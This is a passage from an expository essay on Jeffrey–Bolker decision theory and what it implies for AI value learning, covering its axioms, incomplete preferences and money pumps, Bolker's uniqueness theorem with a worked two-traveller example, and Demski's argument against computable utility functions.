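Broome admits that impartiality is unsatisfactory in one respect. It is accepted because it tests for equal probability, but it does so only if the value of a disjunction is the probability-weighted average of the values of its parts, which is part of what the axioms were meant to establish. He adds that Savage's fourth postulate has the same problem, since swapping the prizes tests for equal probability only if people weight prizes by probability. Mongin and Baccelli see no justification for impartiality apart from its use in deriving a probability measure, and they report that both Bolker and Jeffrey acknowledged this defect.

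Samet and Schmeidler (2019), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, give a reason that uses less of the theory. Suppose E and F are equally desirable events, and H is better news than either. If someone would rather hear "E or H" than "F or H", that is probably because H makes up a larger share of the first, which means E is less likely than F. This argument needs only the rough idea that mixed news is better when more of it is good. But Bea has that idea too, and still gets different answers from the pen and the cruise. The idea therefore supports using such comparisons as evidence about probability, but it doesn't establish that they must always agree.

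The circularity would matter most if the axioms had to convince a sceptic. A value learner can also treat impartiality as a prediction about people's answers and test it by repeating a comparison with a different third proposition. It can also ask people directly which of two things they think is more likely. Joyce's theory starts from such a likelihood ranking as well as from preferences, and Mongin and Baccelli object that this departs from the tradition of deriving beliefs from preferences alone. A system that can ask people about both preferences and likelihoods has little reason to follow that tradition.

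### Endless division and zero probabilities

No person or machine has opinions about infinitely many propositions. A system that stores answers to a finite list of questions has cases it cannot divide further, so Bolker's theorem doesn't apply to it as it stands. Savage's theory also needs infinitely many states, but Mongin and Baccelli note that later theorists adapted it to finite settings without losing much. The finite versions of Bolker's theorem are weaker. Domotor (1978), in *Axiomatization of Jeffrey utilities*, and later Gravel, Marchant and Sen proved that suitable numbers exist for finite algebras, but not how far those numbers can vary.

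Many different probabilities and desirabilities can fit the same finite ranking. Suppose the only question is whether it rains, and Anna prefers dry weather. The averaging axiom then gives the ranking dry ≻ T ≻ rain, where T is the certain proposition. Any probability of rain strictly between 0 and 1 fits this ranking, as do any two desirabilities that put dry weather above rain.

A natural defence of atomlessness is that people can always make finer distinctions if they need to. Anna can divide any case by asking whether a coin tossed in another town lands heads, then whether the next toss does, and so on. She presumably doesn't care about the tosses, so her attitudes to the finer propositions follow from her attitudes to the coarse ones and the chances of the coin. This makes atomlessness a fairly harmless idealisation. The defence also relies explicitly on fair coins, which supports Bolker's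 remark about the disguise.

The ban on zero probabilities has more practical consequences. Suppose A ≻ B and B has probability zero. The desirability formula then gives "A or B" the same value as A, but the averaging axiom requires A to rank above "A or B". The axioms therefore force every proposition in the ranking to have a positive probability. According to Broome, Bolker defends this by saying that an agent can leave propositions with probability zero out of the algebra.

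*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an essay from the LessWrong forum, treats this as a virtue. It argues that a theory should include everything the agent can meaningfully consider, including her own acts, and nothing that she thinks impossible. Savage's theory meets neither requirement, since it gives the agent no probabilities for her own acts and makes her rank acts she thinks impossible.

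Mongin and Baccelli find the implication "unpalatable". In game theory, a player often stays on a path because of what a rival would do if she left it, even though she is sure she won't. An agent who learns over time may also have to deal with something she had ruled out. The same difficulty arose with the person who has firmly decided on one option and can no longer rank the others. Continuous quantities cause a milder version of it. "The temperature at noon is exactly 20 degrees" may have probability zero without being impossible, and the standard algebra excludes it, though it includes "between 19.99 and 20.01 degrees".

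The safest course for a value learner is to give a small positive probability to anything a person might later have to face. Desirability doesn't shrink as a proposition becomes less likely, so the system can still record that one unlikely disaster would be much worse than another.

### Must people be able to compare everything?

Completeness is the axiom people most obviously violate. It requires Anna to rank "my sister moves back to town" against "the local river is clean again", and likewise for every other pair of propositions in the algebra. Writers on AI safety have often defended such requirements by citing coherence theorems, which supposedly show that an agent will make avoidable losses unless it acts as if it were maximising expected utility. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) examines the theorems cited for this claim, including Bolker's, and finds that none of them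 establishes it. Bolker's theorem shows that agents who satisfy the axioms have a representation with P and Q, but it doesn't mention losses or exploitation.

Completeness therefore needs a separate argument. Thornley argues that an agent can have incomplete preferences even though it will choose something when it has to, because there are two ways to lack a preference. If Anna is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to either pot will make her prefer that one. But she may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and still have none when someone adds a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out.

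The usual argument against gaps is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves the agent worse off. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A− the egg alone and B the album. Anna prefers A to A−, but has a gap between B and each of them. She starts with A, swaps it for B, and then swaps B for A−. Her preferences permit both swaps, yet she has lost a dollar. Thornley points out that her preferences don't require her to make both swaps. She can avoid the loss by never choosing an option that she likes less than one she has already turned down, so after giving up A, she refuses A−. This policy protects her from every money pump of this kind and never makes her choose against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. A later essay, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, made the general claim about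 avoidable losses more precise and proved it false.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, whose 2022 book gives the fullest version of the money-pump arguments, replies that a rational choice should depend only on what is still possible, and that Thornley's policy violates this principle. Two people with the same preferences could face the same choice between keeping the album and swapping it for the egg alone. Under Thornley's policy, the one who had earlier given up the egg plus a dollar would have to refuse the swap, while the other could accept it. Thornley's case therefore depends on whether it is reasonable to let past offers affect present choices. People often do this, and Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think that the arguments of Thornley and others challenge Gustafsson's principle.

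Another reply is that an agent who follows the policy will look more and more like one with complete preferences. Once Anna has swapped A for B and refused A−, she behaves as if she ranked the album at least as high as the egg with a dollar. But her values did not settle the choice, and she could just as well have kept A. An observer who saw only her first swap would be wrong to conclude that the album mattered more to her.

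It is hard to defend Bolker's axioms with money-pump arguments, because a trade requires an option that someone can hand over. Nobody can sell Anna a dry day, for example, or buy back her sister's move. A trader can exploit her only through propositions that someone controls, and a great many of the propositions in Bolker's algebra are outside anyone's control.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also expect gaps because some values differ so much in kind that people have no common scale for them. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They cite experiments that found incomplete preferences, and conclude that a utility function can at best approximate what people prefer. A system that fills in the gaps may steer people towards particular careers or forms of society before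 they have formed a view. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, many decision theorists require only that preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that one could fill the gaps in some way that satisfies the axioms.

Bolker and Jeffrey's theory can accommodate this. Bradley's *Revising incomplete attitudes* (2009) drops the assumption that agents have an opinion on everything, which in Bradley's view has little appeal as a description of people or as an ideal. It represents an agent's state of mind by a set of permissible pairs of probability and desirability functions. Under a natural rule, the agent prefers A to B if every permissible pair gives A the higher desirability. Suppose one pair gives the democratic country 10 and the secure one 6, while another gives them 5 and 8. The pairs rank the countries differently, so there is a gap. If a small grant from the new government adds 0.1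 to the secure country on both pairs, they still rank the two countries differently, but both rank moving to the secure country with the grant above moving there without it. Thornley describes the same pattern with the egg and the album.

Averaging still holds in this setting. If every pair ranks A above B, then every pair places "A or B" between them. If the pairs disagree about A and B, they also disagree about whether "A or B" is better than A, so those two are left unranked as well. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau obtained a similar representation for Anscombe and Aumann's theory, which adds lotteries with known chances to Savage's theory. Without completeness, a set of expected utilities replaces the single one.

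A set of functions takes more data to learn than a single function, and it doesn't always determine which option to choose. When it doesn't, a value learner can ask the person, leave the decision open or choose arbitrarily, but it shouldn't report the options as tied. It also shouldn't make the set wider than the evidence supports. Someone who hesitates between two medical treatments may have values with no common scale, or may not know what the treatments involve. In the second case, more information would let them rank the treatments.

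### Other starting points

Samet and Schmeidler keep propositions as the things people rank, but bring back consequences. In their example, Eve has sent a paper to a journal, which will accept it, ask for a revision or reject it. Only these three results matter to her, but she also ranks other events, such as whether Alice or Bob handles the paper. Suppose acceptance is worth 1, revision ½ and rejection 0. If the chances of these results, in that order, are 50%, 30% and 20% with Alice and 30%, 30% and 40% with Bob, then "Alice handles the paper" is worth 0.65 and "Bob handles the paper" is worth 0.45.

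They prove that seven axioms hold exactly when some probability function and some utility function over a finite set of consequences produce the ranking in this way. Two of the axioms closely resemble averaging and impartiality. Another requires Eve to be indifferent to further detail once she knows the consequence, so "accepted" and "accepted, with Alice as editor" must rank equally. Another requires two events to rank equally if they contain each pair of consequences in the same proportions, which one can check from the ranking itself.

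Their system avoids some of the objections to Bolker's. It allows events with probability zero (null events) and identifies them from the ranking. An event is null if adding or removing any part of it never changes a comparison. The system doesn't need continuity, but it still needs a complete ranking of all the non-null events, and possibilities that divide into arbitrarily small parts. If Eve also ranks events under many different assignments of consequences to states, and these rankings fit together in certain ways, a single pair of functions represents them all.

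Most usefully for a value learner, the consequences can be identified from the ranking. An event is a consequence if every more detailed version of it is equally good but some less detailed version is better or worse. These are the concerns discussed earlier, such as being free of pain for someone who wants nothing else. A learner could look for them by adding details to a proposition until no further detail changes its place in the ranking. The weakness is that this assumes there are finitely many consequences and that no further detail matters. Broome's objection to the refreshing swim applies here, since Eve might care less about acceptance if she learned that the journal was about to close.

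One can also skip the ranking and take the desirability formula itself as the axiom. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* does this and calls the formula "Jeffrey's axiom". The theory then consists of this formula and the usual rules of probability, often with V(T) set to 0 for convenience. Other results, such as the link between the desirabilities of a proposition and its negation, follow by algebra.

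This version works for four cases or infinitely many, and requires neither impartiality nor endless division. It can also allow propositions with probability zero, as long as they get no weight in the average. But it assumes that the agent already has degrees of belief and desirabilities, whereas Jeffrey wanted to start from preference alone. Economists have traditionally shared that aim because they can observe choices but not beliefs. A value learner can apply the formula directly if it asks people for numbers. If it observes only which option they picked, it must first derive numbers from comparisons, and Bolker's theorem specifies which patterns of comparison make that possible.

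## Why a ranking does not fix beliefs and values separately

Bolker's existence theorem guarantees that some probabilities and desirabilities fit any ranking that satisfies his axioms. For value learning, it also matters whether other numbers would fit equally well. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory and in Savage's, the only choice left is the scale for utility. Bolker's theory allows more choice, including in the probabilities, so two agents can rank every proposition in the same order and still disagree about what is likely.

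### Bolker's uniqueness theorem

Suppose P and Q represent a ranking on a complete, atomless algebra, where Q is desirability weighted by probability, and the agent isn't indifferent between all propositions. According to the theorem, which Broome sets out in full, another pair P′ and Q′ represents the same ranking exactly when there are four numbers a, b, c and d such that

Q′ = aQ + bP

P′ = cQ + dP

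and these conditions hold:

ad − bc > 0

cV(T) + d = 1

cQ(A) + dP(A) > 0 for every A in the ranking

The condition on ad − bc keeps the ranking from turning upside down. The condition on V(T) gives the certain proposition T a probability of 1, and the last line keeps every probability positive. Dividing Q′ by P′ gives the new desirabilities:

V′ = (aV + b) / (cV + d)

Mathematicians call this a fractional linear transformation. If c is 0, then d is 1, the probabilities stay the same, and V′ = aV + b, which is a positive affine transformation. If c is not 0, the probabilities change as well.

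It is easy to check that such a change preserves the ranking. If A has desirability x and B has desirability y, the difference between their new desirabilities is

(ad − bc)(x − y) / [(cx + d)(cy + d)]

Everything here except x − y is positive, so the new difference has the same sign as the old one.

The converse, that nothing else preserves the ranking, follows from the weighing procedure in Bolker's existence proof. At each level of the ranking, the agent's preferences fix how much every proposition weighs above or below that level, except for the unit. If a level has desirability x in one description and x′ in the other, then x′P′ − Q′ must be a positive multiple of xP − Q. Write k for that multiple, and m for the multiple at another level, with desirabilities y and y′. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

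(x′ − y′)P′ = (kx − my)P − (k − m)Q

So P′ is a combination of P and Q, and substituting it back shows that Q′ is one too.

Broome simplifies the formulas by setting V(T) to 0 in both descriptions, so that good news has a positive desirability and bad news a negative one. Then b must be 0 and d must be 1, which leaves

V′ = aV / (cV + 1)

P′ = P(cV + 1)

where a is positive and cV + 1 is positive for every proposition. The number a only changes the unit of desirability, so c is the one new freedom. A positive c makes good news more probable and bad news less probable. The probability of neutral news, which has desirability 0, never changes. Multiplying the two formulas gives P′V′ = aPV, so weighted desirability changes only its unit. Broome called it a convenient construction, yet on this convention the ranking determines it more tightly than it determines either probability or desirability.

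### Two travellers

In an example by Abram Demski, a traveller must take a left or a right path without knowing where it leads. In L-world, the left path leads to a rich and charitable city and the right path to badlands full of bandits. In R-world, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. Clara thinks the four combinations of path and world are equally likely. David's numbers are calculated from hers using the formulas above, with a = 1 and c = 0.5.

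| | Clara's probability | Clara's value | David's probability | David's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path, L-world (city) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.667 |
| Left path, R-world (swamp) | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.1875 | −0.667 |
| Right path, L-world (badlands) | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |
| Right path, R-world (village) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.4 |

For the first row, cV + 1 is 1.5, so David's probability is 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 and his value is 1 / 1.5 = 0.667. We can meet Bolker's requirement of endless division by splitting each row by coin tosses that neither traveller cares about.

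Clara and David rank the four rows, and every proposition built from them, in the same order. "I take the left path" is worth 0.25 to Clara and 0.222 to David, while "I take the right path" is worth −0.25 to her and −0.286 to him, so both go left. Both consider "This is L-world" neutral news and give it a probability of one half.

But they disagree about how the paths and the worlds are connected. Clara thinks that her choice of path tells her nothing about which world she is in. David thinks that if he goes left, the chance that he is in L-world is 0.375 / 0.5625, or two thirds, and that if he goes right, it is only two sevenths. He treats his own choice as evidence about something it can't affect. A traveller with c = −0.5 would believe the opposite, that going left is a sign of R-world. In this example c can be anything between −1 and 1, so the chance of L-world given the left path can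 be anything between 0 and 0.8. A value learner given only Clara's complete ranking could not tell which of these beliefs was hers.

### Propositions as arrows

Demski uses a picture from the mathematician Scott Garrabrant that makes this easier to understand. Each proposition is an arrow from the origin, with its probability P as the horizontal component and its weighted desirability Q as the vertical component. The arrow's slope, Q / P, is the proposition's desirability. If A and B exclude each other, their P and Q values add, so the arrow for "A or B" is the sum of the arrows for A and B. It points between them, as the averaging axiom requires.

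If we turn all the arrows by the same angle, their probabilities and desirabilities change, but their order by slope stays the same as long as no arrow reaches the vertical, where its probability would be zero. Clara's best and worst rows have slopes of 1 and −1, or 45 degrees up and down, so we can turn her arrows by less than 45 degrees either way. Turning them clockwise by about 27 degrees, and then resetting the scales so that T again has probability 1 and desirability 0, gives David's numbers. Demski turned them 30 degrees counterclockwise and got a traveller for whom the left path is evidence of R-world.

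The picture also shows that the ranking doesn't determine the line of zero probability. That line is the vertical axis here, but any other line through the origin could serve as well, provided that all the arrows lie on one side of it.

Vladimir Nesov had made the algebraic point on the LessWrong forum in 2009. When there are finitely many possibilities, we can choose a scale on which every utility is positive and the probability-weighted utilities add up to 1. These weighted utilities then satisfy all the rules of probability. For example, adding 2 to each of Clara's utilities and halving the results gives 1.5, 0.75, 0.5 and 1.25. Multiplying these by her probability of 0.25 gives 0.375, 0.1875, 0.125 and 0.3125. These products combine Clara's beliefs and values, but they are exactly David's probabilities.

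### What gambles add

We could tell the travellers apart by asking each about a single gamble, in which a fair coin sends the traveller to the city on heads and to the badlands on tails. Clara values this gamble at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, so she is indifferent between it and no news. David values it at 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.667 and would much rather avoid it.

The corresponding proposition, "I reach the city or the badlands", is worth 0 to both. Each agent weighs the city and the badlands by their own probabilities, and David thinks the city is three times as likely, which makes up for how much worse he thinks the badlands are. A gamble replaces the agent's own probabilities with other ones, which separates value from belief.

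Other theories determine more about a person's beliefs and values because they use such gambles as data. But, as Broome explains, a gamble changes causal relations in the world, and the change may be impossible. In one of his examples, whether the weather is fine tomorrow depends on a coin toss, so a person ranking the gamble must imagine that a coin can control the weather. In Jeffrey's theory, people keep their actual beliefs about what causes what, which Jeffrey considered its main advantage.

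*The Measurement of Subjective Probability* (Elliott, 2024) describes the same contrast in terms of structure. Numbers can represent more than an order only if the things ranked have further structure to represent. Savage's acts have a great deal of it because each act assigns a consequence to every state, whereas Jeffrey's propositions have only their logical relations, such as one being the disjunction of two others.

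Frank Ramsey's theory from the 1920s lies between the two. It uses simple prospects of the form "this if p, otherwise that", where the consequences are equally good whether or not p is true. If someone values "a bicycle if it rains, otherwise a mug" as much as a prize whose value is four tenths of the way from the mug's to the bicycle's, their probability of rain is 0.4. Ramsey's probabilities are unique, and his theory needs far fewer prospects than Savage's. Elliott concedes that the theory can't handle most real decisions, which have more than two or three possible consequences, but thinks it is enough for measuring belief.

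*A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that, even with gambles, Savage gets a unique probability only by assuming that a consequence is equally valuable in every state, which his axioms don't imply. Suppose Anna gives rain a probability of 0.4. Someone who gives it 0.8, but enjoys every prize half as much as Anna does in the rain and three times as much in dry weather, would make all the same choices among gambles. A prize worth u to Anna contributes 0.8 × u/2 = 0.4u if it rains and 0.2 × 3u = 0.6u if it is dry, just as it does for her. The paper concludes that nobody can test from choices alone whether Savage's probabilities are a person's real beliefs.

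Without the assumption that outcomes are equally valuable in every state, Savage's theory allows the probabilities of the states to be almost anything, provided that the utilities compensate. Bolker's theorem does not make that assumption, yet it leaves only the number c open. His theory therefore seems less of an outlier than a comparison of the two uniqueness theorems suggests.

### Ways to fix the probabilities

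**Unbounded desirabilities.** If some propositions are arbitrarily good and others arbitrarily bad, c must be 0. Otherwise cV + 1 would be negative for some proposition, a very bad one if c is positive or a very good one if c is negative. In the picture, the arrows come arbitrarily close to the vertical in both directions, so turning them either way would push some past it. The probabilities are then unique, and only the scale of desirability remains to be chosen.

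Most theories rule out unbounded utilities because of the St Petersburg paradox, in which a gamble over ever larger prizes has an infinite expected value. Building that gamble requires freely chosen probabilities, which Bolker's theory does not allow, so the paradox doesn't arise there. But this remedy makes it hard to say which preferences are unbounded. Broome notes that an unbounded ranking cannot have a best or worst proposition, but that many bounded rankings also have neither. Jeffrey gave an exact condition for unboundedness, which Broome finds "intuitively opaque". A finite set of answers always includes a best and a worst proposition, so no data could establish that someone's desirabilities are unbounded.

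A wide range of values still narrows the range of possible beliefs. Suppose that on either path Clara sees the same tiny chance of a windfall worth 100 and of a catastrophe worth −100. Then c must lie between −0.01 and 0.01, and the probability of anything worth between −1 and 1 can vary by less than 1% of itself. Elliott complains that critics often treat any lack of uniqueness as if it left belief wholly undetermined, but the bounds in this case are tight. To use such bounds, however, a value learner would have to know how people rank propositions about extreme outcomes, which few people have thought about carefully.

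Joyce's *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* connects a likelihood ranking with the preference ranking through a coherence axiom. Suppose two good propositions, G and G*, are equally desirable, and two bad ones, B and B*, are equally desirable and equally likely, where G excludes B and G* excludes B*. The agent should then prefer "G or B" to "G* or B*" exactly when she thinks G is more likely than G*. This axiom, together with Bolker's axioms and the usual laws of comparative probability, makes the probabilities unique and makes desirability unique up to the choice of a zero and a unit.

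The drawback is that belief is no longer derived from preference. Joyce gladly accepts this because he thinks deriving the laws of rational belief from those of rational desire leads to an unacceptable pragmatism and forces theorists to assume too much about preferences.

A value learner needs much less than Joyce's full likelihood ranking if it already has a preference ranking that satisfies Bolker's axioms. It only needs to find c, and one well-chosen answer about likelihood can be enough. In the descriptions that fit Clara's ranking, the city has probability 0.25(1 + c) and the badlands 0.25(1 − c). If she says she is equally likely to end up in either, c is 0. The system can then predict her other answers about likelihood and check them against what she says. If they don't match, Clara's reports about likelihood may differ from the beliefs that guide her preferences.

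**Conditional propositions.** Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, keeps preference as the only source of data but lets people rank conditionals, such as "if it rains tomorrow, the trip to the seaside will be cancelled". With V(T) set to 0, the desirability of "if F, then H" is

V(if F, then H) = P(F) × [V(F and H) − V(F)]

The difference in brackets is how much better or worse H makes things if F is true, and the formula weights it by the probability of F. For Clara, "if this is L-world, I take the left path" is worth 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5, the same as "I reach the village". For David, the conditional is worth 0.5 × 0.667 = 0.333 and reaching the village is worth 0.4. So Clara is indifferent between the two and David prefers reaching the village, even though they rank ordinary propositions identically.

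Bradley proves that, given certain axioms, a ranking of such conditionals fixes the probabilities completely and desirability up to its scale. The theorem covers both older theories, since a Savage act is a conjunction of conditionals, each specifying what happens in one state. Its axioms also depend less on expected utility theory for their justification than Savage's fourth postulate or Bolker's impartiality axiom does.

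The theory also needs other strong assumptions. It requires that the probability of "if F, then H" equal the probability of H given F. David Lewis and others showed that this can't hold in general if conditionals obey ordinary Boolean logic, so Bradley gives them a different logic. The agent must also recognise fifty-fifty propositions that make no difference to anything else she cares about, much like tosses of a fair coin. Another axiom requires that for any two prospects there be a third whose desirability is the sum of theirs, and that for every prospect there be another that is exactly as bad as the first is good. Taken literally, this axiom makes desirabilities unbounded in both directions, although Bradley says that a restricted version would be enough but would make the mathematics harder.

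The hardest condition to accept is the one Bradley calls mitigation, which requires that for any two propositions, some further detail would make the first exactly as good as the second. Joyce objects to a similar assumption in Peter Fishburn's theory by asking what could make someone indifferent between an asteroid that destroys all life in the next five minutes and a thousand years of peace and happiness. Bradley replies that mitigation makes the theorem easier to prove but doesn't determine its content. That may be right, but the theorem as it stands still doesn't apply to someone who thinks nothing could make up for the asteroid.

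Conditional questions are also easy to misunderstand. Bradley insists that the agent must judge a conditional with her present beliefs. But someone who hears "If this is L-world, would you want to take the left path?" will probably suppose that it is L-world and compare the two paths on that assumption. Clara and David would both say yes, and the system would not learn how they differ. Choices don't help much either, because, as Bradley says, they reflect attitudes to conditionals only indirectly.

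Of these remedies, likelihood comparisons look the most practical for a system that can talk to people. People already answer questions of this kind, and they don't have to imagine impossible gambles or compensation for the end of the world to do so.

### Why evidence does not separate the descriptions

The two descriptions still give the same ranking as the travellers learn more. If an agent learns E and updates in the standard way, by conditioning, the new probability of A is P(A and E) / P(E), and the new weighted desirability of A is Q(A and E) / P(E). Dividing the weighted desirability by the probability cancels P(E), so the new desirability of A is V(A and E).

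Clara and David already agreed on how to rank "A and E" and "B and E", so after learning E they agree on how to rank A and B. For example, if both learn that they are in R-world, the left path is worth −0.5 to Clara and −0.667 to David, while the right path is worth 0.5 to Clara and 0.4 to David, so both switch to the right path. Bolker's formulas still relate Clara's probabilities and desirabilities to David's, with new constants, so no sequence of such discoveries will make their preferences differ.

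Watching them bet doesn't help either. "I accept the bet and take the left path" is another proposition in the ranking, and both descriptions can be extended to cover it. In David's extended description, a prize is worth more to him when things are going badly than when they are going well, and his accepting a bet is slight evidence about whether he will win. An observer could rule this out by assuming that a dollar is worth the same whatever else happens, but Savage's theory needed that same assumption.

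### Is there a further fact about belief?

Suppose we know only the complete ranking. Either Clara has definite beliefs that we cannot infer from it, or there is no fact about whether she thinks her path is evidence about the world.

In 2000, the philosopher Lyle Zynda raised a related problem that arises even in theories with unique probabilities. If someone maximises expected utility, we can replace each of their probabilities p with 9p + 1, so that the numbers run from 1 to 10. The new numbers don't obey the laws of probability, but we can change the rule for combining them with utilities so that every preference stays the same. According to Elliott, Zynda suggested that only what the two descriptions share is real, which would reduce degrees of belief to a ranking of propositions by confidence.

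Elliott thinks this is the wrong lesson. If physicists measured acceleration on a logarithmic scale, the equation relating it to force and mass would look different but describe the same facts. Similarly, Zynda's numbers and his altered rule express the same beliefs in a new format. A number's meaning depends on its format, so it makes no sense to look for what numbers in different formats have in common.

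This answers Zynda's example, but it doesn't remove the freedom in Bolker's theorem. Clara's and David's probabilities both obey the usual laws, and both travellers combine them with values by Jeffrey's formula. Yet they don't even agree on which outcomes are more likely, because Clara thinks the city and the badlands are equally likely and David does not. If only what the descriptions share is real, there are fewer real facts about belief here than in Zynda's example.

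*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* uses "constructivism" for the view that preferences are basic and probabilities are only a way of describing them. A constructivist would say that Clara and David are the same agent described twice. Nesov drew a similar conclusion from his algebra. He argued that if probability and weighted desirability can trade places without changing any preference, nothing about probability marks it as belief, and an agent's prior probabilities are part of its preferences. Demski also sees this freedom as a feature of the theory. Von Neumann and Morgenstern take probabilities as given, whereas Jeffrey and Bolker require only preferences among things the agent now considers possible, which Demski thinks better reflects the nature of subjective probability. He considers it cheating to rule out the rotation with axioms such as Savage's.

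Realists hold that beliefs exist independently of preferences and help to cause them. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* defends a version of this view that allows for different formats, and proposes a test of when two descriptions mean the same thing. It must be possible to translate the probabilities without using the utilities, and vice versa. Zynda's example passes, since 9p + 1 depends only on p. Clara and David fail. Clara gives the city and the badlands the same probability, while David gives them 0.375 and 0.125, so no rule that uses only her probabilities could produce his. By this standard, they have different minds that happen to produce the same preferences.

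An extreme case favours the realists. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagined a Zen monk who is indifferent between everything. Every probability function fits the monk's ranking, yet the monk could surely still believe that rain is likely. Elliott replies that a belief is a state with a typical causal role, and that this role may not show until the agent starts to care about something. The same idea gives meaning to the difference between Clara and David. Suppose both stopped caring about cities and swamps and wanted only to be in L-world, while the part of them that forms expectations stayed the same. David would then welcome the news that he was going left, and Clara would be indifferent.

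Whether such a difference exists depends on how the agent works. People make predictions about things they don't care about and show surprise when they are wrong, and some machines have one component for forecasting and another for evaluating the forecasts. For these agents, there is a further fact about what they believe, and the ranking is incomplete evidence of it. If an agent's preferences don't come from separate parts, the constructivist may be right that there is no further fact. Nesov has since limited his claim similarly. He applies it to an agent whose way of making decisions is already settled, and allows that probability may be more of a separate thing for someone who starts with a world and only a vague idea of how to act in it.

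Different combinations of beliefs and values can fit the same ranking, so a value learner has to find out which combination is true of a person in order to correct their beliefs while keeping their values. Even whether two people agree about probabilities can depend on which combination the system has chosen for each of them.

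## Does valuing propositions do away with utilities over worlds?

Clara and David each have a desirability for every proposition about the two paths. On one view, these desirabilities are just averages of more basic utilities, one for each complete world. Demski argues against a strong version of this view, reductive utility, in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*.

### Three premises

Reductive utility makes three claims:

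1. The worlds an agent has beliefs about are, roughly, the possible physical configurations of the universe.
2. A rational agent's preferences come from a utility function u that gives each of these worlds a number.
3. The function u is computable. In other words, some program takes a description of a world and a margin of error, prints a number within that margin of the world's utility, and halts.

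Demski didn't recall anyone defending the whole view in writing. He later admitted that he had bundled separate claims into a "false dichotomy", since someone could accept one and reject the others.

Demski objects to treating worlds as physical because this starts from the universe instead of from the agent. People infer both tables and quarks from experience, and they had opinions about tables long before anyone had heard of quarks. Physical worlds are appealing because, if everything consists of particles or fields, a full description of them should settle everything else. But if u takes arrangements of particles as its input, it must also contain a method for detecting whatever the agent values, such as beauty or consciousness, from a list of particle positions.

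The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy accepts this objection but doesn't think it counts against utility functions. Kosoy thinks u should score worlds described in whatever terms the agent's values use, such as people and their welfare, and the agent can learn later how particles make up people. Demski replied that people switch between vocabularies, such as an economist's talk of markets and a hippie's talk of good and bad energy, and that no single vocabulary may capture what they value. Kosoy thinks people switch in this way because they are imperfectly coherent, and that an AI system has to learn this behavior but a theory of ideal agents doesn't have to reproduce it.

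Demski argues against the idea that preferences come from a function of worlds, pointing out that Jeffrey and Bolker's axioms don't mention worlds. Bolker's algebra contains none, since every proposition in it can be divided into more specific ones. Demski finds this realistic, because someone who imagines a world can always add a fact they left out. A believer in reductive utility derives the desirability of a proposition from the utilities of the worlds in which it is true. Demski instead starts with the desirabilities of propositions, and only requires each to be consistent with the desirabilities of the cases we divide it into.

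The usual reason for requiring u to be computable is that the agent has to use it. John Wentworth, commenting on the essay, doubted that agents use it this way. A general can't calculate the probability of victory from everything he knows, but he can often tell which of two plans makes victory more likely. Demski answered that programs like AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, also rely on such rough valuations, but learn them from feedback, which requires something that can score outcomes. This is a good reason to want a computable u when a machine learns from finished games, but a weaker one when the feedback comes from people, who judge propositions and never see a complete world.

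### A button that nobody may ever press

Demski's main argument against computability is an example. An agent can press a button on any day. The outcome is worth 10 if it ever presses the button, no matter which day, and −10 if it never does.

Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.1 to never pressing the button and 0.9 / 2ᵗ to first pressing it on day t, which is 0.45 for day one, 0.225 for day two and so on. At the start, the desirability of the certain proposition is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8. After n days without a press, the agent updates by conditioning:

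P(never) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 / 2ⁿ)

desirability = 10 − 20 × P(never)

| Days without a press | Probability of never pressing | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.78 | −5.6 |
| 10 | 0.99 | −9.8 |

These sums are easy, but no program can compute the utility of a history in which the agent never presses the button. Suppose a program could do it to within a margin of 1. It would halt after reading a finite number of days, say a thousand. A history whose first press comes on day 1,001 has the same first thousand days, so the program would give the same answer for both histories. But their utilities differ by 20, so the answer is wrong for at least one of them.

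The agent doesn't need the utility of an endless history to decide what to do today. It compares 10 for pressing with 6.4 for waiting, and it presses. Demski uses the example only to show that an agent can update such preferences coherently even though u is not computable. The example is based on the procrastination paradox, in which an agent keeps waiting because it trusts itself to press the button later, but he doesn't offer it as a solution to that paradox.

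A commenter objected that Demski had described the worlds badly, since u is trivial to compute if the only worlds are "pressed" and "never pressed". Demski replied that the agent observes neither of these, only what happens on each day, so its worlds have to include the days. Years earlier, in reply to another commenter, he had posed the challenge of finding a way to write worlds as endless strings of 0s and 1s so that u is computable, every world has a string, and every string describes a world. Starting the string with a 1 if there is ever a press, and then recording each day, makes u computable, but a 1 followed by only 0s describes no world.

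One could meet the challenge literally by stipulating that this stray string also means "pressed on day one". But no solution also lets a program work out what happened on each day. If one did, a program could compute u and, if the result was 10, search for the day of the first press, so it would halt on every string. A program that halts on every infinite string never reads past some fixed number of digits, so it can give only finitely many outputs. This program would need infinitely many, because the first press can come on infinitely many different days.

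The example is also weaker than it looks because the agent can compute a very good substitute for u, even though it can't compute u itself. A program could classify a history as "never pressed" if it contains no press in the first twenty days. The agent would assign a probability of less than one in a million to the program being wrong.

### Kosoy's doubts

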